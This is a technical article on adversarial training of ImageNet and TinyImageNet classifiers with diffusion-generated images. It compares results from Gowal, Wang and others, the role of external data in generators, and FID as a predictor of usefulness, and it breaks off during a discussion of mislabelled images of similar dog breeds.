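# Training robust ImageNet and TinyImageNet classifiers on diffusion-generated images

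## Adversarial training, generated images and the datasets

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can make an accurate classifier choose the wrong class by changing the pixels very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures that an attack has altered to cause errors. This method needs more pictures than most datasets contain, so since about 2021 researchers have added pictures made by diffusion models, which generate images from random noise.

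The first large successes came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of photographs only 32 pixels wide. ImageNet, with a thousand classes and much larger photographs, is harder, and so is TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. Reported gains on these two datasets have often been smaller.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the classifier labels correctly under attack within the budget, and clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly with no attack.

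### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its label, f the classifier with weights θ, and L a loss that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

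Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats this step:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x_k),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss. Taking the sign keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The usual CIFAR settings are ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, which is enough for a pixel value to cross the whole permitted range (eight steps). After these steps, the classifier takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

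Ten steps of PGD may not reach the true maximum loss. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss, though they could have missed a rare, isolated one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

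Most of the work on generated images uses a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: pictures that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

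The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean picture. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The second term doesn't use the label y, which is useful for generated pictures because their labels may be wrong. A wrong label can affect the loss only through the first term.

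A classifier can look robust because the test attack was weak. The standard test is therefore AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by this score, or by a lower one if another attack has fooled the classifier more often. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.61% for their best CIFAR-10 model under 20 steps of PGD, but RobustBench lists it at 53.08%.

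### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the need for more data can come from the problem itself and not from the training method. Their example has two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite vectors of length √d, so each coordinate carries a signal of about 1. Each coordinate also carries Gaussian noise of size up to roughly d^(1/4), which is much larger than the signal when d is large. The learner flips the sign of the samples from the second class, averages all the samples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

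One sample is enough to keep ordinary error at or below 1%, because the noise, though large in every coordinate, mostly cancels when summed over all d coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation by shifting each coordinate by ε in the direction that reduces the margin. The shifts add up to about ε · d · d^(1/4), against a margin of about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is larger than roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n samples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and robust accuracy returns only when n is on the order of ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, the expected robust error of any learning algorithm stays close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this literature, calls the difference between the number of samples needed for ordinary and robust accuracy the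 "sample complexity gap".

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the dataset. For a colour picture √d grows in proportion to its width, so the formula gives seven times as many samples at 224 pixels as at 32 for the same ε. That factor should not be taken literally for photographs, because the formula assumes Gaussian data. In the same paper's second example, where coordinates are +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs no extra data.

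On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy on attacked training pictures and attacked test pictures is large. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, yet it reached only 47% on attacked test pictures. Its accuracy on clean test pictures was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, the same procedure left only a small gap.

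### Making labelled images from noise

Training on more real images improves robustness. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2020 reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, and 57.14% without them. But the collection's owners withdrew it because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) looked for a substitute in images from generators trained only on the original training set.

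Such a generator has no source of information that the classifier lacks, so it is not obvious that its images should help. Gowal and colleagues argued that new samples help if they are varied and complement the originals without copying them. They first tested this with deliberately poor images, fitting a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drawing 100,000 blurry samples per class. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points when each batch was 80% real and 20% blurry images, but fell when less than half of the batch was real. Images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, worked far better, giving robust accuracy of 66.10% on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100. Their DDPM was not conditioned on class, so an ordinary classifier had to label each image afterwards.

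A class-conditional diffusion model removes that labelling step. During training, the network is given real pictures with known amounts of noise added, together with their classes, and learns to estimate the clean picture. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and a requested class, say "frog". At each step, the network estimates the clean picture, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate, reducing the noise to the next level on a fixed schedule. When no noise is left, the picture is labelled "frog" because that was the requested class, though it may not show a frog. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) introduced EDM, a design that runs the network twice in every step except the last, so generating a CIFAR-10 image in the standard 18 steps takes 35 runs. *Formalizing the Sampling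 Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models via Adaptive Solvers* (2026) uses 256 steps for ImageNet pictures at 64 pixels.

### The CIFAR recipe

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM and left the rest of the pipeline almost unchanged. Their recipe has four steps.

1. Train a class-conditional EDM on the dataset's own training images. For CIFAR-10 they took the model that Karras and colleagues had released; for CIFAR-100 they trained their own.
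2. Sample between 1 million and 50 million images, the same number for each class. For the 1-million sets they sampled 5 million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets they kept everything.
3. Fill every training batch with a fixed share of real images, which papers call the original-to-generated ratio. It is 0.3 with 1 million generated images and 0.2 with more.
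4. Train the classifier with TRADES at β = 5, attacking real and generated images alike with ten steps of PGD. Keep a running average of the weights, and choose the final checkpoint on 1,024 training images held back for the purpose.

An epoch is still 50,000 images, the size of the real training set, however many generated images are available, so training time per epoch does not change. The best CIFAR-10 result came from a run of 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. In that run, the classifier trained on each real image about 400 times and on each generated image fewer than two times on average.

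The table compares the best results, all from a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters), with the best earlier results that Wang and colleagues list. Each entry gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Extra training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% (85.29%) | 30.03% (60.86%) |
| Real, from outside the dataset | 66.58% (92.23%) | 36.88% (69.15%) |
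| Generated, DDPM | 66.11% (88.74%) | 34.64% (63.56%) |
| Generated, EDM | 70.69% (93.25%) | 42.67% (75.22%) |

These rows come from different papers and differ in training length and other settings, so the differences in accuracy are not due to the images alone. Wang and colleagues' runs with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 give a cleaner comparison. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at 54.37% but fell to 45.29% by the end of 400 epochs, a decline known as robust overfitting. With 1 million generated images, the best checkpoint scored 63.35% and the last 63.50%. Five repeats of the run with generated images varied by only about 0.12 points, far less than the nine-point gain in best accuracy.

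In April 2026, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million generated images, led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking with 73.71% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' model still led on CIFAR-100 with 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 figure may not be able to rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that level off near 90%, and people in a small study also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack at 8/255 sometimes changed what a 32-pixel image appeared to show.

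### Four datasets and two budgets

Applying the recipe to ImageNet changes the image size, the number of classes, the number of real images per class, and usually the attack.

| Dataset | Resolution | Classes | Real training images per class | Usual ε (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 500 | 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 500 | 8/255 |
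| ImageNet | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 4/255 |

Robust accuracy on TinyImageNet cannot be compared with robust accuracy on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both test TinyImageNet at 8/255, the CIFAR budget. Work on ImageNet generally uses half that budget. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) both use 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Any classifier does at least as well against the smaller budget, and usually much better, so an ImageNet score above the 31.30% that Wang and colleagues reached on TinyImageNet does not indicate a better method. Scores also cannot be converted from one budget to the other, because robust accuracy falls at different rates for different classifiers as ε grows.

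## Choosing the diffusion model and its training data

For the CIFAR results, the generators were always trained only on the classifier's own training images. On TinyImageNet, two groups also used generators trained on all of ImageNet, and these helped far more than one trained on TinyImageNet alone.

The table shows the four main results, with the settings that Wang and colleagues list. Every classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters, and the attacks use ε = 8/255.

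| Generated images | Generator learned from | Real share of batch | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues) | – | 1.0 | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| 1 million, EDM (Wang and colleagues) | TinyImageNet | 0.4 | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| 1 million, DDPM (Gowal and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.3 | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
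| 1 million, EDM (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.2 | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

TinyImageNet's 200 classes are all ImageNet classes. Both groups could therefore take a published ImageNet generator that draws at 64 pixels and request only those 200. (One footnote in Gowal and colleagues' paper names StyleGAN2, a different kind of generator, but their main text and another footnote name the ImageNet diffusion model.)

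Using a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy by 1.84 points and clean accuracy by 2.06. Switching to the ImageNet EDM added another 7.90 points of robust accuracy, about four-fifths of the total robust gain of 9.74, and 11.57 points of clean accuracy.

The 1.84-point gain is the less certain part because its baseline comes from the other group. Gowal and colleagues used different code and a different optimiser for the training attack. They also tested with an extra attack on top of AutoAttack and reported the lower score. These differences probably matter little. The extra attack lowered the scores of their CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.13 points at this budget. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, Gowal and colleagues averaged 54.44% over ten runs with this network, and Wang and colleagues got 54.37%. The ten runs had a spread of 0.39 points, so the 1.84-point gain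 is probably real, but its size could easily be off by several tenths of a point.

The 7.90 points come from a better comparison, because Wang and colleagues trained both classifiers with the same network, batch size, number of epochs and TRADES weight (β = 8, higher than the 5 they used on CIFAR). The share of real images changed from 0.4 to 0.2, but it is unlikely to explain much of the difference. On CIFAR-10 with 5 million generated images, changing this share between 0.3 and 0.2 changed robust accuracy by 0.2 points or less. The generators also differed in more than their training photographs. Wang and colleagues trained the TinyImageNet EDM themselves, but used the ImageNet EDM that Karras and colleagues had released.

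The two ImageNet rows are harder to compare because the two papers may have used epochs of different sizes. Wang and colleagues report that they beat the DDPM result with a smaller batch and fewer epochs. Gowal and colleagues describe their standard run as 400 epochs of CIFAR-10's size, or about 20 million training images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, twice as many as CIFAR-10. If Wang and colleagues counted epochs of that size, their classifier trained on 40 million images, and their run was longer than the DDPM run.

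### Outside photographs that arrive through the generator

A natural reading of these results is that the ImageNet generator brings in external data, meaning real images from outside the target training set. The classifier doesn't train on those images directly, but it trains on images generated by a model that did. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their generators use no external datasets except for TinyImageNet.

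The TinyImageNet EDM was trained on 500 photographs per class, and the ImageNet EDM on about 1,280. Across TinyImageNet's 200 classes, the ImageNet EDM therefore had roughly 156,000 more photographs, which is more than TinyImageNet's entire training set. It was also trained on about a million photographs of the other 800 classes, from which it can learn about water, glass, hands and lighting, though not what a goldfish looks like.

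Two further results support this reading. In the table, the older DDPM, trained on ImageNet, beat the newer EDM, trained on TinyImageNet, by 3.26 points. The second result comes from ordinary, non-adversarial training. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) added Wang and colleagues' generated images to the training sets of a smaller WideResNet. Clean accuracy rose by 1.20 points on CIFAR-10, 2.83 on CIFAR-100 and 11.42 on TinyImageNet (from 61.95% to 73.37%). CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have the same number of real images per class, but only the TinyImageNet generator was trained on more than the dataset's own images. Siedel and colleagues attribute the larger gain to TinyImageNet being a more complex dataset. That may explain part of it, but an 11-point rise in clean accuracy is what one would expect from adding real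 photographs.

CIFAR-100 is also evidence against that reading. It too has 500 real images per class, and a generator trained only on CIFAR-100 worked well. Going by Gowal and colleagues' figures, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without generated images scores about 28.3% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues reached 35.65% with 1 million EDM images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs, the same settings as their TinyImageNet run. The gain is about seven points, compared with 1.84 on TinyImageNet.

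So 500 photographs per class can be enough, and something else must have limited the TinyImageNet EDM. One possible reason is that images 64 pixels wide are harder to learn than images 32 pixels wide. Another is that Wang and colleagues filtered their CIFAR-100 images but not their TinyImageNet ones. They also published no quality score for their TinyImageNet EDM, so it may have been a poor model, and the 1.84 points may understate what a generator trained on TinyImageNet could do.

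The main objection to the external-data explanation is that the ImageNet generator is also a better generator. Quality clearly matters, since the EDM result is 4.64 points above the DDPM result when both use ImageNet as the source, though the difference in training length may account for some of that. But the 7.90-point gap is between two generators of the same design, and the additional photographs probably account for much of the difference in their quality, so to that extent generator quality and external data are the same explanation.

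Two experiments would help to separate them, and neither paper includes either one.

- Train the classifier directly on all of ImageNet's photographs of the 200 classes, about 256,000 of them, shrunk to 64 pixels. If it also reaches 31.30%, the generator has added nothing that the photographs did not already contain.
- Train an EDM on ImageNet, but limit it to TinyImageNet's 500 photographs for each of the 200 classes. If its images still help as much, the benefit comes from general skill at drawing and not from extra examples of the classes being tested.

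A generator trained on ImageNet adds no outside photographs to an ImageNet classifier's training data, so the comparable TinyImageNet gain is 1.84 points, not 9.74. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.86 points on ImageNet at half the perturbation budget, which is consistent with expecting the smaller gain.

The test images may also have leaked into the diffusion models' training data. TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images, 50 per class, come from ImageNet. If they came from its training set, both ImageNet generators were trained on the images used to score the classifiers, and these images made up about 4% of the generators' training data for each TinyImageNet class. Wang and colleagues say only that TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the test images could instead have come from ImageNet's validation set, which also has 50 images per class.

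A leak might not have changed the scores much, because the generator would have had to reproduce test photographs closely and the classifier would have had to train on those copies. A leak is easy to check for by shrinking ImageNet's training photographs to 64 pixels and looking for matches among the test images. Anyone building on the 31.30% figure should do this first.

### Generators for ImageNet itself

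ImageNet classifiers usually take images 224 pixels wide, so the 64-pixel generators are of little use for training them. Most of the available alternatives generate images at 256 pixels or more. They differ in how they work and in how much they were trained on images outside ImageNet.

Pixel diffusion removes noise directly from the pixel values, as EDM does on CIFAR. For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a pixel diffusion model that generates 256×256 images and was trained only on ImageNet. This keeps the comparison fair, since the generated images draw on no outside data. The drawback is that the network has to process every pixel value at every step, and a 256×256 colour image has 196,608 of them, 64 times as many as a CIFAR image.

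Latent diffusion reduces that work. An encoder compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent code, and the diffusion model learns to generate new codes, which a decoder turns into pixels. LightningDiT, a transformer that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a code with 256 positions and 32 numbers at each, or 8,192 values, 24 times fewer than the image has pixel values. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used LightningDiT to generate 4 million images for adversarial training on ImageNet.

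LightningDiT's transformer learns from ImageNet, but its encoder, VA-VAE, also depends on images from outside ImageNet. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) explains that codes with many numbers per position reproduce pictures well but are hard for a diffusion model to learn. VA-VAE addresses this with an extra training loss that makes a linear map of the code at each grid position resemble the features DINOv2 computes for the same part of the picture. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision model that Meta trained on 142 million images, most of them from the web.

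This makes LightningDiT a borderline case. The transformer learns to generate codes of ImageNet pictures, and DINOv2 only contributes information about which pictures are alike, which it learned from many more photographs than ImageNet contains. These extra photographs influence the generator in a much more limited way than on TinyImageNet, where the generator trained on the extra photographs themselves. Their influence could still matter, because pictures that are easier to model may come out more accurate and more varied. Running the same adversarial training with an aligned and an unaligned encoder would show how much it matters.

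Many other recent latent models have the same problem. According to *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), the MAE-TOK encoder is also trained against DINOv2 features, and RAE uses DINOv2 itself as the encoder. *VFM-VAE* (2025) builds its encoder on pretrained vision models of this type. The older, widely used Stable Diffusion encoder comes from a text-to-image system, so it isn't ImageNet-only either. A paper's claim to use no external data can therefore be wrong even if its diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet.

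Text-to-image models are the clearest case of external data, because they learn from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web. A gain in robustness from their images may be useful in practice, but it can't show that diffusion makes better use of ImageNet. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained directly on web photographs. Text-to-image models also take a written description instead of a class number, which makes the labels less reliable. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a prompt with only that word could produce either.

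The choice of generator therefore depends on the purpose. A test of whether generated images can replace missing data should use a generator whose parts were all trained only on the target training set. Someone who just wants the most robust classifier can use any generator, but the baseline should then have access to the same outside data, for instance by starting from a pretrained network.

### Whether FID predicts usefulness

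Papers on image generation usually rank models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record its internal features for every image. They then compare the mean μ and covariance C of the real images' features with the mean μ′ and covariance C′ of the generated ones:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(C + C' - 2(CC')^{1/2}\big)$$

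A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. Wang and colleagues concluded from their CIFAR-10 experiments that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. The next table compares some of their results with those of Gowal and colleagues, who tried five kinds of generator. All results are for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images.

| Generator | Group | FID | Robust accuracy |
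|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit (blurry images) | Gowal and colleagues | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | Gowal and colleagues | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, an adversarial network | Gowal and colleagues | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, an adversarial network | Gowal and colleagues | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | Gowal and colleagues | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| EDM, 5 sampling steps | Wang and colleagues | 35.54 | 57.78% |
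| EDM, 10 sampling steps | Wang and colleagues | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| EDM, 20 sampling steps | Wang and colleagues | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| EDM, 40 sampling steps | Wang and colleagues | 1.88 | 63.03% |

Within the EDM rows, robust accuracy rises whenever FID falls, as Wang and colleagues claim, and it peaks at 20 steps, where FID is lowest. When they improved the sampler of an older diffusion model, FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98 and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. With EDM, though, going from 5 steps to 10 added five points of robust accuracy, while going from 10 to 20 added only half a point.

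FID is a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of generator. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but when the same group tested both, robust accuracy was 2.56 points lower with StyleGAN2's images. VDVAE has a far better FID than the Gaussian fit, but robust accuracy was barely higher with its images. EDM stopped after 5 steps has a worse FID than BigGAN but led to higher robust accuracy, although those two results come from different groups.

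The likely reason is variety. FID compares only averages and covariances, so a generator can score well while producing many near-copies of the same pictures. Gowal and colleagues tested variety more directly by pooling 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images, then finding each generated image's nearest neighbour in Inception's features. For an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each set. For BigGAN, 70% were other BigGAN images, which suggests that its images were too alike or too far from real ones. The figure was 45% for StyleGAN2 and 42% for DDPM. StyleGAN2's images were also slightly more often closest to a training image than to a test image (28.1% against 27.2%), a sign of mild memorisation, while DDPM's were closest to training and test images equally often.

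BigGAN's lack of variety also affected training. When Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images alone, robust accuracy on the real test set was 58.43% with DDPM images and 43.34% with BigGAN images. The BigGAN classifier scored more than 50 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real ones, because the BigGAN images were easy and little of the robustness it learned on them carried over to real images.

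How much image quality matters also depends on the classifier's capacity. Gowal and colleagues proved that a classifier of unlimited capacity doesn't need a generator that matches the real distribution, as long as every realistic image has some chance of appearing, the labels are right, and the generator never produces images that fool the labelling classifier. A small classifier has to use its limited capacity on whatever images it is given, so a close match to real images matters more. In one of their experiments, BigGAN images stood in for real data and 99% of the training images were Gaussian blurs. When the remaining 1% included all ten classes, the largest network scored 17 points higher than the smallest. A generator that is good enough for a large ImageNet network may therefore not help a small one.

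Comparisons between record-setting models can't isolate the effect of FID. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, credit Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 score of 73.71% partly to images with an FID of 1.65, against 1.82 for Wang and colleagues' images. But Bartoldson and colleagues also used six times as many images, a larger network and five times as many epochs. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% with Wang and colleagues' images, using a vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, so the change of network more than made up for the higher FID.

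Siedel and colleagues tested the link between FID and usefulness by making FID worse. They repainted generated images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures. On CIFAR-100, where 70% of the training images were generated, clean accuracy was highest with 40% of the generated images repainted, and robustness was highest with 50%. These proportions gave FIDs of 9.55 and 13.06, compared with 3.32 without repainting. When they trained only on generated TinyImageNet images, robustness was highest with every image repainted, which raised FID to 39.12.

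Robustness here means accuracy on common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. AutoAttack instead tests accuracy on images altered specifically to fool the classifier, and gains on common corruptions often don't carry over to it. Siedel and colleagues found that TrivialAugment, a standard set of random image edits, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under corruption from 48.84% to 65.87%. Wang and colleagues tried five comparable methods in adversarial training with generated images on CIFAR-10, and none improved accuracy under attack over simple cropping and flipping. Repainting might well fail to improve it too. The StyleGAN2 result is better evidence against relying on FID, because it comes from adversarial training.

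Siedel and colleagues measured an FID of 17.67 between TinyImageNet's photographs and the ImageNet EDM images that gave the 31.30% result. The same generator scores 1.36 against ImageNet. They attribute the difference to using an ImageNet model to imitate TinyImageNet, though different ways of shrinking the photographs may also have contributed. An EDM trained on TinyImageNet would probably have scored much lower than 17.67, since the CIFAR-100 EDM reached 2.09 with the same number of images per class. If so, choosing by FID would have meant choosing the TinyImageNet EDM, which gave 23.40%.

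Guidance, a sampling setting that pushes each image towards its requested class, is another problem for the 256-pixel models because it can make the images less varied. *AlignTok* (2025) reports that, for LightningDiT after a short training run of 64 epochs, guidance improved FID from 5.14 to 2.11 but lowered recall, an estimate of how much of the real data's variety the images cover, from 0.62 to 0.58. After 800 epochs, guidance improved FID from 2.17 to 1.35 and recall stayed at 0.65. The setting with the best FID therefore does not always produce the most varied images, and Gowal and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training needs variety.

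FID is useful for rejecting a broken generator or tuning the sampler of a good one, but not for choosing between LightningDiT at 1.35 and VFM-VAE at 1.31. A more informative test is to generate a modest set of images with each candidate, with and without guidance, and train the same classifier on each set. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 generated images raised robust accuracy by about 4.5 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so differences between generators may show up well before anyone generates millions of images.

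## Covering many classes with few images each

A generator for TinyImageNet has to learn 200 classes and one for ImageNet 1,000, with far fewer photographs per class than CIFAR-10 provides. This could weaken the method in several ways. The generator may copy the few examples of a class instead of producing new images. It may confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, and produce images that do not match the requested label. A fixed number of generated images also leaves fewer for each class when there are more classes.

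### Images per class

The table divides 1 million generated images equally among the classes of each dataset.

| Dataset | Real images per class | Generated images per class | Generated images per real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| ImageNet | about 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Matching CIFAR-10's 100,000 generated images per class would take 20 million images on TinyImageNet and 100 million on ImageNet. Matching only its ratio of 20 generated images to each real one would take 2 million on TinyImageNet and about 26 million on ImageNet.

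Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on smaller generated sets. The best robust accuracy rose by 1.34 points with 5,000 images per class (50,000 in total), by 4.48 points with 10,000 per class, and by 8.98 points with 100,000 per class. The gains on other datasets look similar, at 1.84 points on TinyImageNet with 5,000 images per class and about seven points on CIFAR-100 with 10,000. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the number of images per class determines the gain.

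But the ImageNet EDM also supplied 5,000 images per TinyImageNet class, and robust accuracy rose by 9.74 points, so 5,000 per class is enough for a large gain if the images are good. The similarity between 1.34 and 1.84 is probably a coincidence, because the two runs repeated each image a very different number of times. Over 400 epochs, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on each of its 50,000 generated images about 280 times. The TinyImageNet classifier trained on each of its million images about 24 times, assuming epochs of 100,000 images.

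A thin budget is a more plausible obstacle on ImageNet, where 1 million generated images are fewer than the real ones.

### What CIFAR-100 rules out

CIFAR-100 has 500 real images per class, the same as TinyImageNet, and adding images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-100 raised robust accuracy by about seven points. The gain is approximate because Wang and colleagues list only two results without generated images, both from runs of 200 epochs instead of 400, and neither used the WideResNet-28-10 that reached 35.65% with generated images. The slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10 scored 28.86% without them, 6.79 points lower. For the much larger WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 38.69%, a gain of 8.66 points.

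A baseline would have to be wrong by about five points to bring the CIFAR-100 gain down to TinyImageNet's 1.84. TinyImageNet's lower starting score doesn't explain the difference either, because robust accuracy rose by about a quarter of its starting value on CIFAR-100 and by only about 9% of it on TinyImageNet. So a shortage of real images per class can't be the whole explanation.

The remaining possible explanations are resolution, the quality of the generator and the number of classes. The ImageNet EDM's images had the same resolution and 200 classes as TinyImageNet, and the classifier learned a great deal from them. If resolution or the number of classes limited the TinyImageNet result, it was probably by making it harder for the EDM to learn from TinyImageNet's 100,000 photographs.

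Two more runs would help separate these causes. The first would train both the EDM and the classifier on TinyImageNet shrunk to 32 pixels, which changes only the resolution. The second would keep the images at 64 pixels and use 100 of the 200 classes, though that also halves the number of photographs.

### Copies of the training images

Training a diffusion model penalises the squared error of its estimate of the clean picture. For a finite training set, the estimate with the lowest possible error has an exact formula. Given a noisy picture x, a noise level σ and a requested class c, it is a weighted average of that class's training pictures y:

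$$D^*(x;\sigma,c)=\sum_{i\in c} w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y_i\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weights are largest for the training pictures closest to x. As the noise level falls, almost all the weight goes to one picture, and the sampler produces a copy of it. A perfectly trained TinyImageNet generator would only return copies of the 500 training pictures in each class. Real generators make new pictures because the network can't fit this formula exactly and instead blends features of many pictures, including some from other classes.

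Generated images that merely copied the real ones wouldn't do much harm, but they wouldn't help either. The classifier would in effect train on the real images more often, and robust overfitting would continue. On CIFAR-10, however, Wang and colleagues found that generated images reduced robust overfitting. The nine-point fall in robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the last shrank to 6.86 points with 50,000 generated images and disappeared with 500,000.

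They report no overfitting curves or check for copies on TinyImageNet, so copying remains possible there. But copying is unlikely to explain why TinyImageNet does worse than CIFAR-100, because memorising 100,000 photographs at 64 pixels should be harder for a network of a given size than memorising 50,000 at 32.

The check takes little compute. It compares each generated image's distance to the nearest of 50 training photographs of its class with its distance to the nearest of 50 photographs the generator never trained on. The distances should be measured in a classifier's internal features, as in the nearest-neighbour test of Gowal and colleagues. If the training photographs are closer for much more than half of the generated images, the generator is copying. Fifty photographs are a tenth of a TinyImageNet class, so the test should be repeated with different groups of training photographs.

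### Similar classes and wrong labels

ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and some differ only in small details. For example, a Norwich terrier's ears stand up, while a Norfolk terrier's fold over. If a generator draws the wrong ears, the image has the wrong label even if it looks good.

Suppose the generator confuses the two breeds, so that 20% of the generated pictures showing a Norfolk terrier are labeled "Norwich terrier". If 80% of each batch is generated, 16% of all the Norfolk pictures in training have the wrong label. The clean term of the TRADES loss is then lowest when the classifier gives Norfolk a probability of 84% and Norwich 16%. The classifier still chooses the right breed, but Norfolk's margin over Norwich falls from 100 percentage points to 68, which leaves an attacker a smaller gap to overcome.

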